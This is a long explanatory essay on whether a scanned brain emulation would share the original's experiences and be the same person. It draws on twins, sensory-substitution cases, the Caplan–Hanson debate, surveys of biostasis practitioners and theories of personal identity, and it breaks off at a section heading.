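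The analogy between the brain and a window for the mind doesn't work well. Conscious Entities' *Downloading Hauskeller* points out that what is outside a window carries on when someone blacks it out. If the brain were only a window, a person knocked out by a blow to the head should wake up remembering what he had been thinking in the meantime.

Hauskeller also doubts that a perfect functional copy would have the same experiences as the original, even if it had some. He argues that two works of art can look identical and be about different things, so two brains with the same structure might differ in what their states mean or feel like. Conscious Entities replies that a book gets its meaning from the people who write and read it, whereas a brain is where meaning comes from, so the comparison may not hold. Hauskeller calls such a difference conceivable but perhaps unlikely, and gives no reason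 to expect it in practice.

The more modest claim that an emulation needs some of the body's signals has better support. Zanichelli and colleagues say an emulation might need to include hormones, signalling peptides and ion concentrations, and that experts disagree about whether to model the whole body, the whole brain or only parts of the brain. Hormones travel in the blood and can alter the activity of many brain regions at once. Someone whose thyroid gland produces too little hormone often becomes tired and low in mood, with no change in her memories. A copy of Maria without such signals could lose her usual moods in the same way.

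One argument against modelling the whole body is that a brain never deals with a stomach directly. It gets nerve signals and chemicals from the stomach, and if a program delivered the same ones at the right times, the emulated brain couldn't tell the difference. Zanichelli and colleagues describe this kind of program, which turns sights, sounds and body-wide signals such as hormones into input for the brain model. They propose to find out by experiment which signals the model needs, starting with worms, fish and flies. Such experiments could show which signals affect behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues take no position on consciousness or on whether an emulation would preserve someone's personality.

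Most current models leave out nearly all the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole groups of neurons. These chemicals are also harder to record on a large scale than electrical activity.

### People whose bodies or senses have changed

Twins can't tell us what a change of body does to someone, because neither twin has changed bodies. Some other people come closer.

In 1971, when he was 19, Ian Waterman lost all sense of touch and limb position below the neck after an infection. His muscles still worked, but at first he couldn't control them. Over several years he taught himself to sit, stand and walk by watching his limbs and thinking about each movement, and if the lights went out he would fall. The neurologist Jonathan Cole, who studied him for decades, describes this as a daily marathon. Waterman remained conscious and recognisably himself without the sense of limb position, which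 most people never notice they have. But he still received a lot of sensation from his body, including pain, heat and cold, and normal feeling in his head.

People with locked-in syndrome have the opposite problem. They are awake and can usually feel their bodies, but can move little except their eyes. In 2011 Marie-Aurélie Bruno and her colleagues published a survey of members of a French patients' association, who answered with their carers' help. Of the 65 people who rated their well-being, 47 said they were happy and 18 unhappy. Happy people may have been more willing to reply. Still, most people would probably have predicted a much worse result, so we should be cautious about predicting that life in an artificial body would be miserable or empty.

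Unlike those two cases, cochlear implants involve an artificial sense. An implant picks up sound with a microphone and stimulates the hearing nerve through about 12 to 22 electrodes, which replace thousands of hair cells. Many adults who get an implant after losing their hearing say that voices sound metallic or cartoonish at first and more natural after some months. Michael Dorman and his colleagues studied people with an implant in one ear and normal hearing in the other, who could compare the two directly. They altered recordings played to the good ear until the sound matched what the person heard through the implant. The matching recordings varied between people and often sounded more like a muffled or distorted voice than the robotic buzz researchers had used to imitate implants.

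Even a crude artificial signal can produce real hearing, though things may not sound the same, and the brain partly adapts to it. Artificial vision is less advanced, but Hauskeller describes how William Dobelle's team connected a video camera to blind people's visual cortex, which let them make out the outlines of objects and find their way around. An emulation might similarly find that coffee tasted wrong for the first few months.

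His other example is Neil Harbisson, a colour-blind artist who uses a device that turns colours into sounds. Harbisson gets much of the same information as other people, but he hears colours instead of seeing them, so his experience is quite different. This doesn't contradict Chalmers, because the sounds reach Harbisson's brain by a different route and the organisation is not the same. But it matters for anyone designing a virtual body. A copy that could identify every smell in Maria's kitchen would not necessarily smell them as Maria does, unless the signals arrived in the same neurons in the same pattern.

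All these people have living brains in living bodies. Their experiences suggest that someone can lose or replace much of their bodily input and still have a full mental life, but they can't show what would happen if all of it changed at once.

### Mistakes in the scan

The arguments from gradual replacement apply to a perfect copy, and no real scan would be perfect. Software can join the fibres of two neurons or stop following a fibre partway along. Modellers also have to fill in values that the images don't show. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, recordings of the brain's activity often can't determine these values, because several different sets would fit the same recordings. Two models of Maria might then behave alike in every test anyone had tried and still work differently inside. If experience depends on fine organisation, their experiences might also differ.

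Some mistakes would be obvious to the copy. If the model made her sense of smell too weak, she would remember how coffee used to smell and complain. Unlike in Joe's case, the organisation has changed here, so her reports can change with it. She might not notice other mistakes. If an error affected her memory of the smell as much as the smell itself, the two would still match. The worst errors would be in the parts of the brain that monitor the rest. Patients with Anton syndrome don't know that they are blind, and a badly scanned copy could be just as confident that she felt exactly as she did before. Her reassurance would then be poor evidence that the scan had gone well. Maria, or someone who knew her, might be a better judge.

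### Running fast or slow

Changing the speed of an emulation seems less likely to change what it feels. If everything in the copy's brain and in her virtual world slowed down by the same factor, events would still happen in the same order and take the same number of steps. She would say the music was playing at its usual speed, and she couldn't detect the change with a clock in her world because the clock would have slowed down too.

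Chalmers admits that his switching thought experiment can't quite prove that speed makes no difference to experience. A circuit that runs much faster or slower than the rest of the brain couldn't replace the original, so one can't switch between the two. Speed alone might still change an experience of red into one of blue, but he thinks it would be very arbitrary if speed could do this when nothing else could.

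A change of speed would matter much more when the copy dealt with the outside world. Hanson's ems live through millennia in a single human year. If Maria's copy ran a thousand times faster than Maria, a ten-second pause in their conversation would seem to the copy to last nearly three hours. At the Fudan simulation's slower speed, an hour's visit from Maria's daughter would seem to last 30 seconds. A robot body would be useless at either speed unless someone adjusted its senses, because a falling cup would seem to hang in the air at the fast speed and to be on the floor already at the slow one.

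## Does the case of twins show that a copy would be someone else?

If Maria survived the scan, she and her copy would be two individuals, as she and Clara are. Many people conclude that the copy could not be Maria. Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, argues in Scientific American's *Why the “You” in an Afterlife Wouldn't Really Be You* that a copy of your mind is "no different than a twin", and that no twin looks at a sibling and thinks, "There I am." Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

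1. After the copying there are two individuals, the woman who gets up from the scanner and the copy, because either could die while the other went on living.
2. If both of them were the Maria who lay down in the scanner, they would also be each other.
3. The woman who gets up is the Maria who lay down.
4. So the copy is not.

Step 2 uses a rule of numerical identity. If Mary Ann Evans is George Eliot, and George Eliot is the author of *Middlemarch*, then Mary Ann Evans is the author of *Middlemarch*. By the same rule, two different women can't both be the Maria who lay down. But that Maria could still be the woman who gets up, the copy, or neither, and we need step 3 to decide between these possibilities. Some theories of personal identity contradict step 2 or step 3, but twins are supposed to make the argument convincing without any theory.

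### What twins can prove

Twins are good evidence that being very similar to someone does not make you that person. Chalmers makes the point with an imaginary twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same conscious states. Either of them could be killed while the other survived, so they are two people. Chalmers concludes that an upload would not necessarily be him just because it had the same organisation as his brain. But something else about the upload, such as how it came to have his memories, might still make it him.

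Twins also illustrate step 2. Both grew from one embryo, and if each of them were that embryo, they would be each other.

But they don't support step 3. Shermer's remark about siblings compares two people who are alive at the same time, so it shows only that the copy isn't the woman who gets up. It leaves open whether the copy is the woman who lay down. When Maria looks at a photograph of herself aged ten, she does think "There I am", and the copy would think the same about that photograph, but Clara wouldn't.

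Jason Malloy, a reader commenting on Econlib in 2009, wrote that if someone made a clone of you with all your memories, neither of you would volunteer to die, because you would be as separate as identical twins. He is probably right that neither would volunteer, but the copy would refuse for the same reason Maria would, so their refusals can't show which of them is the earlier Maria.

People usually defend step 3 by imagining the scan from the inside. You lie down, look at the ceiling, hear the machine stop and get up again. *Your transhuman copy is of questionable value to your meat self*, a forum post by Usul, describes the result as "You are still just you in your meat brain." Shermer argues similarly against the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, whose essay *Killed by Bad Philosophy* (2010) presents brain preservation followed by uploading as a cure for death. According to Shermer, Hayworth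 distinguishes a person's memories from their point of view and expects the point of view to wake up wherever the complete memories are. Shermer replies that if the person were still alive, there would be two points of view, and "you" would not suddenly have both.

In *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, Wiley (2023) calls this reasoning circular. Anyone who uses "you" for the person in the old body from the start will conclude that "you" are still in the old body. The copy could equally say that she lay down that morning, looked at the ceiling and found herself somewhere new. Wiley adds that an experimenter could reverse the two experiences. Suppose Maria wears a virtual reality headset that suddenly shows her a beach halfway through the scan, while the copy wakes in a virtual room exactly like the scanner room. The copy's experience now continues smoothly and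 Maria's changes abruptly, but nobody would say that the headset had turned Maria into the copy.

A better defence of step 3 doesn't depend on how the scan feels. Suppose Maria has a harmless scan, the clinic stores the data, and ten years later somebody runs it. It would be very strange if Maria, who is at her desk translating, stopped being Maria then. Her living brain and body give her a strong claim to still be Maria. Wiley can accept this, since he regards the woman in the old body as one continuation of Maria. But he denies that she is the only one, so he has to give up step 2.

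### Splitting an embryo and cloning a donor

Twins and clones suggest different answers about whether the original survives. When an embryo splits evenly, the original can't be both twins, and neither has a better claim to be it, so it seems natural to say that two new embryos have replaced it. But when researchers clone a cat from one of her skin cells, she is still the same cat, and the kitten is a new animal.

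Whether copying a person is more like splitting or cloning depends on the kind of copying.

| Kind of copying | Who is there afterwards | Nearest case in biology |
|---|---|---|
| Scan that Maria survives | Maria's body and one copy | Cloning a living donor |
| Scan that destroys her brain, one copy | One copy | Cloning a dead donor |
| Scan that destroys her brain, two copies | Two equal copies | An embryo splitting |

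If Maria survives, cloning is a good comparison for her body, because she keeps her old brain while the copy runs on new hardware. But unlike a clone, the copy would have Maria's memories. If memories determine who someone is, there are two equal continuations again, as with the embryo. Wiley takes this view. He accepts that one body is the original and the other a copy, but thinks that the mind has divided like a cell, leaving no original. So neither comparison can show whether the copy is someone else until we know whether the body or the mind determines who someone is.

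If the scan kills Maria and there is one copy, the twin argument doesn't apply, because only one individual is left. Chalmers describes how to extend it. In his example, someone uploaded Dave yesterday without harming him, so there are now BioDave and DigiDave. We naturally think that BioDave is Dave, with a right to Dave's possessions and friends, and that DigiDave isn't. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see why he would be Dave if the scan had destroyed BioDave, since destroying BioDave doesn't seem to change who DigiDave is.

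Embryos make this a little less odd. Some fertility clinics have removed a single cell from an embryo of about eight cells for genetic testing, and everyone treats the rest as the same embryo. If the embryo had instead split into two halves of four cells and one half had died at once, many people would say that the embryo had survived with a loss of cells. But if both halves had lived, they would hesitate to call either one the original. Our judgement about one half seems to depend on what happened to the other. That may only mean that we judge embryos loosely, since we rarely need to know which one is the original.

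Two copies from a destructive scan are the closest match to identical twins. Both start at the same moment with the same memories, and no original is left for step 3 to apply to. Tyler Bauer's *The Problem of Smith* complicates the case by adding a survivor. Smith pays to have his mind moved into a new body, but the technician secretly makes two, and the old Smith, who was supposed to die, wakes up as well. Smith₁ has the body that walked into the laboratory, while Smith₂ and Smith₃ each have the experience Smith paid for.

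Bauer thinks that one man can't be three and that any choice among them based on mental patterns would be arbitrary. He concludes that people have souls, which nobody can duplicate, and that the real Smith is whichever one has Smith's soul. On this view the question has an answer, but we couldn't find it, because all three would behave the same and each would feel sure he was Smith. Likewise, if an embryo had a soul before it split into twins, one twin may have kept it while the other received a new one, and we couldn't tell which.

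### Brain twinning

*Would You Survive Brain Twinning?*, a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, applies embryo splitting directly to uploading. In its example, a patient called C has an untreatable illness. Surgeons transfer his consciousness to an artificial brain, and his old body dies and is buried. The question is whether C has survived.

Masataka Watanabe, a neuroscientist at the University of Tokyo, proposed the operation. He thinks that if a computer runs a scan of a dead brain, the dead person does not live on, so he wants the patient's consciousness to continue without a break. The idea comes from an existing operation for severe epilepsy, in which surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Patients keep their memories and personalities, but after the more extensive forms of the surgery each half seems to respond independently.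 Watanabe takes this to mean that one stream of consciousness can become two without anybody dying, though researchers disagree about how many minds such patients have.

Research Features' *Rethinking our consciousness* (2022) describes the procedure:

1. Engineers build an artificial brain from simulated neurons, using wiring traced in the brains of dead people. They train it, for instance with a lifetime's worth of video, until it works like a human brain that belongs to nobody in particular.
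2. Surgeons cut the corpus callosum and two smaller connecting bundles, and insert a thin sheet with electrodes on both sides. The cut fibres grow onto the sheet, and each living half of the brain begins to exchange signals with an artificial half.
3. The patient recalls memories, either naturally or because the electrodes prompt them. The artificial halves recall them at the same time and store them.
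4. The living halves shut down. The artificial halves carry on, and engineers join them together.

Nobody has done any of this. Watanabe says the hardware might be ready in a decade or so if all goes well, but expects it to be harder to tune the simulated neurons until they behave like a mammal's brain. The result would differ from the usual idea of a brain emulation, because it would start with other people's wiring and acquire C's memories later. It is unclear how much of his temperament would come with them.

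In the Oxford post's account, there is one mind before the operation and two after the cut. There are still two when each living half has an artificial partner. Once the artificial halves separate from the living ones and join each other, there are three: one in each living half and one in the joined artificial halves. If surgeons also reconnected the living halves, there would be two.

According to the post, if C is a human organism, he survives the surgery and then dies of his illness. If he is a mind, the later minds may be very like his, but they can't all be him, since one could die while the others lived. Whether an embryo survives splitting into twins is a similar question, and the post's answer to both is "Maybe. Yes, and also no". The post suggests that C would do better to ask whether what matters to him continues. On some philosophical views it would, provided his consciousness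 carries on and the later minds share his memories, preferences and ways of thinking.

The comparison with twins in the name "brain twinning" fits the cut through C's brain, but not the transfer to a machine. An embryo can divide into two similar groups of its own cells, so there is no reason to prefer either. Two of C's three later minds are living halves of his own brain, but the third is a machine that learned his memories from them. If the surgeons reconnect the living halves, the man in the hospital bed has the whole of C's brain, and he and the machine seem much more like a donor and a clone.

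The procedure may not avoid the problem of a surviving original, either. If there are three minds at the end, two of them are still in the sick body. They remember agreeing to the operation, and they are about to die. The artificial mind's smooth transition is little help to them. Watanabe might prevent this by letting the living halves of the brain fail while they were still connected, so that no separate mind was left behind.

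Another difference is that an embryo has no brain when it splits, so it has no memories to pass on and no fear of what comes next. "Yes, and also no" is a comfortable answer to whether the embryo survives, because it can have the definite meaning that the cells live on but no single later embryo is the earlier one. C, however, wants to know whether he will wake up. First Things' *The Elephant in the Room* (2009), a blog post replying to a different debate, insists that this question has a yes-or-no answer, and that being unable to discover the answer doesn't show that there isn't one. The logical point is fair, but the post's main evidence that survival is all or nothing is a strong feeling that it must be, and an embryo might have felt the same if it could feel anything.

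### "I just got smaller"

The debate that First Things joined was between Bryan Caplan and Robin Hanson. Years before they argued about whether ems would have feelings, they had disagreed over lunch about whether an upload of Hanson would be Hanson. Caplan described the lunch in a November 2009 post, *What's Really Wrong With Cryonics*, now on Bet On It. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that someone will later revive them. Hanson had estimated how many extra years of life he could expect from having his head frozen. Caplan was disturbed to learn that Hanson would be satisfied with an upload instead of a living brain.

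Caplan asked Hanson whether he would still be alive if he were uploaded during his lifetime and someone then blew off his biological head with a shotgun. Hanson replied, "I'd say that I just got smaller."

This challenges step 1. Hanson accepts that the head could die while the upload lived, but denies that this makes them two people. One of your hands can also be destroyed while the other survives, but that doesn't make you two people. On his view, the head and the upload are both parts of Hanson, and he can survive losing one.

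He expanded on this in *Philosophy Kills*, on Overcoming Bias, where he writes that a mind consists of signals between brain cells. It already has many parts, including two halves that would each feel like you if separated, and it feels like one thing because the parts synchronize their feelings. If someone moved the information in your brain into two new sets of parts, you could call one of them the real you, perhaps because it was closer to where you had been, but the choice would be arbitrary because each would feel as much like you as you now feel like yesterday's you.

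Hanson's own account of the brain makes the joke about getting smaller hard to accept. He says the two new versions might feel like a single person if they were tightly linked. But no signals would pass between Maria and her copy, and neither would feel the other's headache. By the standard that makes two halves of a brain one mind, they would be two minds, and the shotgun would end one of them completely. A reader called Blackadder made the point more bluntly on Econlib, imagining a mad scientist who straps you to a table, gives your memories to a clone and says he isn't killing you, just making you smaller.

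Over lunch, Hanson had also said that it all depends on what you choose to define as you. Caplan objected that in that case he could live almost for ever by defining himself as his Y chromosome, his writings or carbon. When Hanson answered that there are limits to what a person can identify with, Caplan wondered why Hanson didn't try to overcome them with psychiatric drugs or brain surgery. Another reader, Rafal Smigrodzki, had a better answer than Hanson's. He identified himself with the memories and tendencies that distinguish him from everyone else. An accurate upload would hold all of these, while his writings and Y chromosome hold only a tiny fraction. This explains why an upload is a more serious candidate for being you than a chromosome is, but two uploads would hold them all equally well.

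The next day, on Econlib, Caplan offered a bet. Hanson would choose some science for him to read, and Caplan would report honestly whether it had changed his confidence. If he became less confident, he would pay Hanson for the time spent choosing the readings. If he became more confident, Hanson would pay him for the time spent reading them. Hanson turned down these terms. Caplan had predicted this because he thought they disagreed about starting assumptions, not science. He seems to be right about identity, since a physicist could tell Maria exactly how many brains were running and what each was doing, and she might still not know which of them to call herself.

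First Things took Caplan's side and proposed a test of Hanson's confidence. While you sleep, a machine painlessly uploads your brain, destroying it, and then writes the data into a new biological brain that is certain to respond as the old one would have. Someone who was sure of surviving should agree to this for almost any payment, but First Things suspects that Hanson would ask for a great deal. Perhaps he would, but his reluctance may not show that he doubts he would survive, since people also hesitate to step onto a glass floor that they know will hold them.

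### What people who preserve brains expect

Caplan thought Hanson was typical of people who want to be frozen. Ben Best, then president of the Cryonics Institute, replied in a comment on the post that only a small minority of them wanted uploading, and that most hoped to get their own bodies back, young and healthy.

A more recent survey found wider support for emulation. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed researchers, clinicians, managers and funders who work on preserving the dead for possible revival. They invited 46 people between April and June 2025, and 22 answered. In one question, they asked respondents to imagine the best possible emulation of themselves and say whether it would be a revival that let their experience continue.

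| Answer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly or fully expect that it would | 13 | 59% |
| Lean towards yes | 3 | 14% |
| Unsure | 1 | 5% |
| Lean towards no | 1 | 5% |
| Mostly or fully expect that it would not | 4 | 18% |

73% at least leaned towards yes and 23% towards no. McKenzie and colleagues also cite a 2023 survey of cryonicists, about half of whom thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter. Professional philosophers are less hopeful about teletransportation, as in Parfit's case of the replica on Mars. In another survey McKenzie and colleagues cite, 40% of them called it death and 35% called it survival.

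The practitioners are a small group with reasons to hope that revival is possible, and those who didn't want to be preserved themselves answered on behalf of someone who did. The question also concerned people who had already died, so nobody had to say whether an emulation would be the same person as an original who was still alive, which is the case the twin argument is about.

Asking the first emulations wouldn't settle the disagreement. One practitioner pointed out that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would be enthusiastic, while an emulation of someone with philosophical doubts would be upset to learn what it was. An emulation of Hanson would presumably be pleased to have survived, and an emulation of Caplan might insist that Caplan was dead.

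## What do theories of personal identity say about copies?

Whether Maria's copy is Maria depends on what makes someone the same person at two different times. Philosophers have proposed several answers, and the easiest way to compare them is to try each one on the same five cases:

1. Clara, Maria's identical twin.
2. A newborn clone of Maria.
3. One copy, after a scan that destroys Maria's brain.
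4. One copy, after a scan that Maria survives.
5. Two copies, after a scan that destroys Maria's brain.

Assume that the copies are accurate and conscious.

### Maria as an animal

Olson argues in *To be human is to be animal* that we are biological organisms, a view called animalism. If animalism is right, Maria exists for as long as a particular human animal stays alive, whatever happens to her memories. An emulation isn't an animal, so it can't be her. If the scan kills her, she doesn't survive in any of the copies. If she survives the scan, she is the woman who gets up from the scanner, and the copy is somebody new. Clara and the clone are separate animals, so they are separate people.

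Olson's best-known argument is about thinking. A human animal is sitting at Maria's desk. It has a working brain, so presumably it thinks. If Maria is something other than this animal, two thinkers are at the desk, each convinced that it is Maria, and she can't tell which one she is. The simplest way to avoid this conclusion is to accept that Maria is the animal.

The usual objection to animalism is that we seem to go where our brains go. In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Weber imagines surgeons destroying every part of you except your brain, which they keep working normally. Your thoughts would continue, so it is hard to deny that you would still exist, but a brain on its own hardly seems to be a human animal. Some animalists reply that the animal would survive too, in a very reduced form, because the brain sustains the abilities special to that kind of animal. But this reply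 makes the brain so important that their view becomes much less distinct from theories based on the mind.

Conjoined twins raise a separate problem for animalism. *Animalism and the Varieties of Conjoined Twinning* (2016) considers twins who have two heads but share most of a body. If there are two people and only one organism, they can't both be the organism, because then they would be the same person. So it seems that neither is. And since these twins are the same kind of thing as everyone else, none of us would be an organism. An animalist can answer that such twins are two organisms that share some parts. Some real pairs have two hearts and two spines, which makes this answer more plausible. Ordinary twins don't raise the problem, because they have two bodies as well as two minds.

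Olson (2022), in *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism*, questions whether transferring information to a computer would be enough to move a human being there. He also asks whether the procedure might serve our interests equally well even if it could not move us, an idea close to Parfit's view.

### Psychological continuity

In the seventeenth century, John Locke argued that you are the same person as anyone whose past experiences you are conscious of, even if that person had a different body. Thomas Reid found a flaw in this. In his example, a boy is beaten for robbing an orchard. He grows up to be an officer who remembers the beating, and then an old general who remembers being the officer but has forgotten the beating. If memory determines identity, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy.

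Later philosophers replaced direct memory with *psychological continuity*, an overlapping chain of memories, intentions and character. This chain links the general to the boy through the officer. In the narrow version, the chain has to run through one continuing brain, so no scan could preserve Maria. In the wide version, anything can cause the continuity, including a microscope and a computer, so a single copy made by a destructive scan would be Maria.

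*Personal Identity and Uploading* (Walker, 2011) gives a good argument for caring more about the mind than the body. In it, aliens who can see the future tell you that within twelve hours you will have a massive stroke and lose many of your memories and much of your intelligence. They can't prevent it, but they can make a perfect replica of you with healthy arteries. Only one of the two bodies can go on living. Most people Walker asked chose the replica. He assumes that you are choosing selfishly and would rather live on after the stroke than die. In that case, he argues, you could choose the replica only because you expected to survive as the replica. His survey was informal, though, and people might want their memories and character to continue without believing that the replica would be them.

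In another of his cases, you learn that aliens have been replacing everyone's body with an exact duplicate every night, to protect us from radiation. If your identity depends on your body, you are less than a day old. But few people who learned this would stop using their driving licence or looking after their children.

Walker also considers what could happen if courts treated replicas as new people. Someone who believed he would survive as his replica could commit a murder, have himself replicated and destroyed, and escape punishment because the replica would be legally innocent. This is a good reason to hold replicas responsible for what their originals did, but the usefulness of a legal rule may not show that a replica is the same person as the original.

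The theory faces a problem when a destructive scan produces two copies. Each continues Maria's psychology equally well, but they can't both be her. Many philosophers therefore add that continuity preserves identity only if it doesn't branch, which means Maria ceases to exist when there are two copies. Applied strictly to the wide version, this rule has an absurd result when the scan is nondestructive. Maria's psychology branches then too, so even the woman who gets up and goes home is no longer Maria.

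Robert Nozick's *closest continuer* theory avoids this. It holds that Maria is whichever later individual continues her most closely, provided that the resemblance and causal connection are close enough and nobody else ties. The woman who gets up has Maria's mind and body, while the copy has only her mind, so the woman is Maria. If the scan had killed her, the copy would have been Maria. If it had killed her and produced two equal copies, neither would have been Maria, because they would have tied.

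But then someone's identity can depend on events that don't affect them. Suppose a scan destroys Maria's brain and the clinic sends the data to two computers, but a power cut stops the second one from starting. The copy on the first computer is Maria. Without the power cut, that copy would have been a new person and Maria would be dead, although nothing in the first computer would have been different. Picking one of the two copies to be Maria would be no better. Walker compares this to holding a lottery among all existing copies of *Hamlet* to find out which one is the real *Hamlet*.

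Parfit (2007), in *Persons, bodies, and human beings*, replies that identity can depend on outside facts, just as being an only child depends on whether your parents have other children. This makes the dependence less mysterious. But a child whose sister is born in another city only stops being an only child, while Maria is supposed to lose her life. So either the power cut saved Maria's life, or being Maria matters less than it seems.

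### Two people from the start

The philosopher David Lewis kept the usual rules of identity by holding that there was more than one person before the copying. He thought of a person as stretched out through time, as a road is through space, and made up of *stages*. On his view, if Maria survives the scan, there are two people, who shared all their stages until the scan.

In *You & Yours*, Cushing (2020) explains this with a courtroom story about a rich man whom an alien machine has duplicated. One of the duplicates, who is fighting his brother for the money, compares himself and his double to two Michigan highways that share a stretch of road before they part. He also compares them to conjoined twins, except that they share a period of time instead of organs.

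The brother's lawyer objects that the man must always have been two people without knowing it. Another possible objection is that the number of people depends on the future. The number who sat in Maria's chair at her tenth birthday party would be one if the clinic cancels her scan, and a thousand and one if it makes a thousand copies.

Lewis answers that we don't always count this way. A pedestrian who crosses the shared stretch of highway crosses one road, even if it has two numbers. In the same sense, there was one girl in Maria's chair, because there was one stage. This resolves the birthday party case, but it doesn't help Maria much when she lies in the scanner hoping to survive. If the clinic shuts the copy down after a minute, one of the two people who shared that hope gets what she wanted and the other doesn't, although they were thinking the same thought with the same brain.

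Another question is which stages belong to one person. Many philosophers who hold this view accept that any collection of stages makes up an object, even the early part of a trout's life combined with the late part of a turkey's. Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, points out that the existence of this object doesn't mean a trout has turned into a turkey. Likewise, combining Maria's life and the copy's into one object doesn't show that Maria became the copy. For Lewis, psychological continuity makes stages belong to one person, so it again matters whether that continuity needs a brain.

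Twins come close to fitting Lewis's account, since Maria and Clara grew from one embryo. If that embryo was a stage of both their lives, they were already two people, sharing their first days. But the embryo had no mind, so if stages have to be connected by memories or intentions, the twins never shared a stage.

### A person who divides

In *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, Wiley and Koene (2016) recommend *branching identity*, Wiley's idea that a mind can divide like a cell. On this view, a single copy continues Maria whether or not she survives the scan, and if there are two copies, both continue her. The power cut no longer matters, because nobody's claim to be Maria depends on what is happening on another computer.

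Wiley argues that identity belongs to a pattern, which two bodies can have at once, and that the pattern becomes two patterns when their experiences start to differ. This is a reply to the objection that two individuals who are both Maria must be each other. Wiley and Koene distinguish identity from survival. An 80-year-old may have none of the memories or opinions he had at ten, and on some definitions his identity has changed completely, but we don't usually think the boy died.

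These replies remove the contradiction by changing "identity" to mean something more like descent. Two later minds can both come from Maria's without being each other, just as two sisters can come from the same mother. This is coherent, but it means the copy is not Maria in the sense that Mary Ann Evans is George Eliot. People who deny that the copy is Maria are denying identity in that sense.

### Does slow replacement make a difference?

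Many people who would refuse a destructive scan think they could survive having their neurons replaced by chips one at a time, as Joe's are in Chalmers's thought experiment. Wiley and Koene argue that this is inconsistent. They assume that both procedures work perfectly and produce the same artificial brain, atom for atom. They compare each with a third procedure, *instant replacement*, in which a tiny device settles beside every neuron and learns to do its job, and then all the devices take over at once.

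A brain built from a scan might be on the other side of the room, while instant replacement happens inside the skull. But even there, each device is about 10 to 100 microns from the neuron it replaces. For the 86 billion neurons in a human brain, the smaller distance adds up to:

86 billion × 10 microns = 860 kilometres

If distance mattered, there would be either a limit, so that Maria survived at 93 centimetres and died at 94, or a gradual change, so that a brain built two metres away was only partly her. Wiley and Koene find both ideas absurd and conclude that distance is irrelevant. If so, scanning and instant replacement are equally good or bad.

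Wiley and Koene use the same reasoning for speed. Replacing a whole brain in 100 days means replacing about 10,000 neurons every second, and doing it in one day means replacing about a million. As the process gets faster, it approaches instant replacement. There is no believable speed at which Maria would die, given that the finished brain is the same. So she survives either all three procedures or none, and they think she survives all three.

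The argument resembles the puzzle about a heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to stop it being a heap, yet a single grain isn't a heap. Wiley and Koene reply that everyone agrees a heap differs from a grain, whereas the question here is whether slow replacement differs from scanning at all. But someone who already believes the two differ can say that the small differences add up, even if nobody can find the point where they start to matter.

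Weber thinks an object can survive gradual replacement of its parts but not sudden replacement of all of them. A tree stays the same tree as it replaces its leaves, and a car stays the same car when a mechanic changes the brakes. But if the mechanic scraps every part overnight and builds the same model from new ones, the result is a new car. Weber argues that speed matters only because it affects *immanent causation*, an object's power to bring about its own later states. A new part becomes one of the object's own parts by working alongside the others for a while.

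He illustrates this with an object that has 100 parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to settle in. If *r* parts are replaced in each unit, there are 3*r* unsettled parts at any moment, so the share of the object's next state that comes from its own settled parts is:

(100 − 3*r*) / 100

The share of parts that are settled is 97% if one part changes at a time, 85% if five do, 70% if ten do, and zero if all 100 change at once. Weber concludes that slow replacement changes a single brain from biological to silicon, while instant replacement and scanning destroy the brain and supply another. If Maria survives only as long as her brain does, she can survive slow replacement but not instant replacement or scanning.

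Weber admits that at some speeds there may be no definite answer to whether she survived, but points out that the same is true of cars. His argument also depends on the narrow version of psychological continuity or something like it, which supporters of scanning reject. He claims only to show that preferring the slow method is reasonable, not to refute them, and he seems to succeed. It is less clear why a chip that works perfectly from the first second should need time to settle in. If it doesn't, his argument counts against replacing everything at once but not against replacing it very fast.

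### Novels and paintings

Goldwater objects that slow replacement isn't uploading. If you replaced a sheet of paper bit by bit, nobody would say you had faxed it, because nobody else would have received a fax. Similarly, nothing leaves Maria's head when chips replace her neurons. She ends up as a cyborg whose artificial brain is a single object, and changing its parts doesn't get her out of her body.

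Scanning a brain is like sending a fax. The original paper stays where it is, and the machine sends instructions for printing another sheet. Goldwater concludes that a person could be uploaded only if she were information rather than the brain that stores it. A novelist who wants her book to survive doesn't mind which copies remain, but a painter whose canvas burns won't be as content with a good reproduction. Uploading can preserve a person only if she is like the novel, an abstract object that can exist in many places at once.

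This conflicts with animalism, but Goldwater thinks it also conflicts with the usual psychological theories, because they treat a mind as one particular thing. Locke imagined a prince's soul moving into a cobbler's body and taking the prince's memories with it, so the soul is moved rather than copied. A supporter of the wide version could answer that nothing has to move, as long as Maria's memories reliably cause the copy's. That seems a fair answer for a single copy, but with two copies the supporter again has to forbid branching or find some way to allow it.

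Walker accepts that a person is like a novel in one respect, which he explains with the distinction between a *type* and its *tokens*. If the word "the" appears twenty times on a page, the twenty printed words are tokens of a single type. Likewise, the many copies of *Hamlet* are tokens of one play. Walker thinks "the same person" can mean either the same token, which requires the same body, or the same type, which requires the same psychology.

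If a scan destroys Maria's brain, the token is gone but the type survives in each copy. If she survives the scan, she is the same token and the same type as before, while the copy is only the same type. This explains why she seems to have the better claim to being Maria, though the copy has some claim too. Walker thinks losing the token is a real loss, which it would be reasonable to accept to escape a devastating stroke, but perhaps not to save three weeks on a journey to Mars.

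Eric Olson argues that people can't be abstract, because abstract objects don't do anything and people obviously do. Parfit objected that we don't love a type in the way we love a person, and that a type couldn't love us back. Goldwater, who reports both objections, replies that people do love symphonies, and that when we say Maria runs, we could mean that the body in which she exists runs. Walker's version depends less on these replies, because he can say that the tokens do the running and loving.

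It is harder to say which changes a type can survive. If Maria's type is the exact state of her mind, her type changes whenever she learns something, and she and her copy stop sharing a type almost at once. If a type allows for change, we need a rule for how much, and the comparison with a play helps little because a play's text mostly stays the same. No sensible rule would include Clara, whose memories are her own. Clara and the clone are tokens of Maria's genome, apart from a few mutations, but they are not tokens of Maria.

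### Parfit's transplants

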